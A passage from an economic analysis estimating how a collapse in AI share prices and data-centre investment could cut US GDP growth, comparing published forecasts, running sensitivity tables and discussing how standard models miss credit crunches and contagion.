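No such downturn came in time to test the scenario. Hyperscalers were on course to double their capital expenditure in 2026, AI shares kept rising until October, and the IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% for the year. Growth well above 0.8% therefore doesn't show that Slater was wrong about what a downturn would do. If he expected growth of 2.3% without a downturn, his scenario implies a loss of about 1.5% of GDP, but his forecast may have been lower.

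The sell-off came closer to his assumptions. The Nasdaq fell 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November. If technology shares stay low and companies cut their investment, growth in 2027 will be a much better test of his estimate.

### Two milder estimates

Capital Economics is more optimistic, mainly because it considers a smaller shock. Neil Shearing estimates that US growth would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, EconoTimes reported on 11 November, but he counts only the effect of a pullback in AI investment. His colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely as long as households and businesses keep buying more AI services, though he lists lower share prices, tighter credit and limits on data-centre building as separate risks.

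In *The American Stock Market as a Financial Risk*, Dugger, McNally and Medley discuss an estimate of the effects of a 30% fall in the whole US stock market. They wrote the paper for a working group of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. It seems to date from around 2000 and is not about AI. They describe the longer-term effects in a standard forecasting model as "rather benign", but much of their argument is about why the model might be too optimistic. The same percentage fall would do more damage to the economy now because households own many more shares.

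| Source | Date | What goes wrong | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | November 2026 | The data-centre boom ends and AI share gains disappear | Growth 0.5 points lower in the first year and 0.25 in the second |
| Capital Economics, in EconoTimes | November 2026 | Companies cut back AI investment | Growth about 0.3 points lower |
| IMF, in 中财网 | October 2026 | Investors lose confidence in AI, and investment and share prices drop | Output 1.8% lower by 2028 |
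| Oxford Economics, in Pringle | October 2025 | Technology investment slows and technology shares fall, probably by about 25% | Growth of 0.8% in 2026 |
| Dugger and colleagues | Around 2000 | The whole stock market falls by 30% | "Rather benign" in the longer term |

### Adding up the two cases

The smaller and larger cases provide a simple check on these models. For each, the table adds lost household spending, at 2.7 cents per dollar of lost wealth, to lost data-centre investment, assuming 75% of that investment goes on imports.

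| | Smaller case | Larger case |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in household spending | $270 billion | $540 billion |
| Lost investment in US goods and work | $21 billion | $105 billion |
| Total | $291 billion | $645 billion |
| Total as a share of GDP | 0.9% | 1.95% |
| After knock-on effects | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| After knock-on effects and interest-rate cuts | 0.85% | 2.0% |

The calculation estimates the knock-on effects by removing the tenth of household spending that goes on imports, then multiplying by 1.5. It uses the interest rate cuts that the Taylor rule implied earlier, 0.7 percentage points in the smaller case and 1.4 in the larger one. If each point of cuts raises GDP by 0.5% after about two years, a fairly cautious assumption, the cuts cancel most of the knock-on effects and the loss is close to the simple total.

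In the larger case, growth depends heavily on how quickly the loss comes. If half of it came in the first year, the economy would grow by 1% to 1.5% a year for two years, instead of 2.3%. If all of it came in the first year, before lower interest rates had any effect, GDP would shrink by about 0.4%, which would almost certainly count as a recession.

Households usually adjust slowly, and companies would finish many of the data centres they had started, so the two-year path is more likely. In the slides for his talk, *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Josh Bivens similarly suggests that share prices could take more than a year to fall, which would make the loss in any one year smaller.

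### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes only one assumption in the larger case. The starting point is the simple total of 1.95% of GDP, which excludes knock-on effects, interest-rate cuts and losses from debt.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range tested | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households' losses on shares | $20 trillion | $10 trillion to $37 trillion | 1.1% to 3.3% |
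| Yearly spending cut per dollar lost | 2.7 cents | 1.18 to 3.5 cents | 1.0% to 2.4% |
| Cut in data-centre investment | 50% | 10% to 100% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| Import share of that investment | 75% | 90% to 50% | 1.8% to 2.3% |
| Further loss for each dollar of lost US output | None | None to 50 cents | 1.95% to 2.7% |
| Interest-rate cuts | None | 1.4 points to none | 1.25% to 1.95% |
| Cut in lending after credit losses | None | $140 billion to $1.26 trillion | 2.1% to 2.9% |

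The size of the fall in share prices matters most, followed by how much households cut their spending for each dollar they lose. A household loss of $37 trillion would mean that all shares had halved, not just those of AI companies. If the fall in prices and the cut in spending per dollar were both at the top of their ranges, the economy would lose 4.2% of GDP, as much as in the 2008 crisis. If both were at the bottom, it would lose 0.7%.

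Lowering the import share from 90% to 50% adds only half a percentage point to the loss, although this share has had much more public attention. Even stopping all data-centre investment would do less damage than a further $10 trillion loss on shares.

The figures for lending are the least reliable. They are based on the smallest and largest cuts in lending that could follow from $140 billion of credit losses, depending on whether investment funds or banks bore the losses. They are also based on a guess that borrowers spend 25 cents less for each dollar they can't borrow. Large companies could often find the money elsewhere, while a small builder might have to stop work.

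### Why the estimates differ

Economists hardly disagree about the effect of investment alone. Furman's 0.3% for the building boom, Shearing's 0.3 points and the $105 billion loss in the larger case are all about the same size. Menzie Chinn goes a little further in Econbrowser, arguing that the end of the boom would have almost no net effect on GDP if lost investment and lost imports have similar knock-on effects.

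The estimates differ mostly because they treat share prices differently. Shearing's estimate leaves them out, Furman removes only the AI gains, and Mitra and Rapach consider falls of up to 50% in the whole S&P 500. Bivens notes that AI-related companies supplied only about 50% to 60% of the market's growth since 2022. Shareholders would therefore keep much of what they had made if a collapse erased only those gains, but not if panic spread to other shares.

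Oxford Economics estimated a fairly large economic loss from a fairly small fall in share prices, probably because it expected households to react strongly. In late 2025 households owned about $51 trillion of shares, and AI-linked companies made up about 44% of the S&P 500. A 25% fall in those companies' shares would have cost households roughly $5.6 trillion. Around that time, the firm estimated that households cut spending by 5 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, which implies a cut of $280 billion, or 0.9% of GDP. At 2.7 cents, the cut would have been 0.5% of GDP. The firm has since lowered its estimate to 4 cents, so the same model would probably give a smaller loss today.

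The estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. In Furman's simulation, the Fed follows its rule automatically, whereas real officials would have to decide whether falling share prices or high inflation worried them more. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in October that AI could let the economy produce more without necessarily pushing up inflation, according to 凤凰网. If shares collapsed because AI had disappointed, he would have less reason to expect this and might be more reluctant to cut rates.

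These estimates include losses on debt only indirectly, if at all. Those losses are one reason Krugman, who reasons from past crashes instead of a model, is much gloomier. Chinn calls the view that growth would stay positive "a sort of consensus", but many of the economists use similar figures for imports and household spending and leave out the same risks, so they could all be wrong for the same reasons.

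### What the models handle badly

FRB/US represents lenders mainly through interest rates. In the model, borrowers pay higher rates when lending looks risky, but they can generally still get a loan. In a real panic, lenders refuse even sound borrowers at any interest rate, so the model leaves out the main reason financial crises are so damaging.

An estimate can be much too low if falling prices lead to a financial crisis. In 2007 Frederic Mishkin, then a Fed governor, used the Fed's FRB/US model to simulate a 20% fall in house prices and concluded that prompt interest-rate cuts would keep the damage small. House prices then fell by more than a quarter. The Fed cut rates almost to zero, but GDP still fell by about 4% because banks and other lenders failed or stopped lending.

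Models that treat all lenders as one average lender also leave out how losses are spread among them. Suppose ten banks have $10 of capital each and together lose $20. If each loses $2, all ten can probably keep lending, but if two of them lose $10 each, both fail, and depositors may start to worry about the other eight.

It is hard to tell where losses would fall in the AI industry. *IMF Warns That AI Bubble Could Take Down the Entire World Economy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the IMF examined 14 circular deals made since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of investment in shares and $650 billion of debt in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one important customer could not keep its promises, several companies would lose revenue, the value of their shares in that customer, and their ability to repay their own debts. A model that estimates these losses separately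 will underestimate the chance that they happen together.

Regulators have the same problem. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said on 10 November that complex AI financing makes it harder to judge whether the other party to a deal can pay, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). The article says AI-linked borrowing is expected to exceed $800 billion in 2026.

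Standard models also understate how quickly fear can spread. People in Furman's simulation learn from patterns in past data, so they don't rush to sell together when they see others selling. Dugger and colleagues made a similar criticism decades ago, warning that investors copy one another and that trouble spreads between markets, so prices fall much faster than they rose. Employers who see a crash on the news may also stop hiring before they lose any customers.

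Models can also overestimate the damage. Household spending rose in 2022, although the wealth effect implied it would fall. Furman's simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which businesses could keep after a collapse if the technology worked.

In the larger case, with half of the loss in the first year, growth would still be a little over 1%. A credit squeeze would have to reduce output by nearly another $400 billion to bring growth to zero. By a rough calculation, lenders would have to cut their loans by about $1 trillion within the year to cause that, assuming borrowers spent 25 cents less for each dollar they could not borrow and knock-on effects added half as much again. Banks could cut lending by that much if they bore all of the $140 billion of losses in Hepp's worst estimate, but he expects most of the losses to fall on investment funds, which borrow much less.
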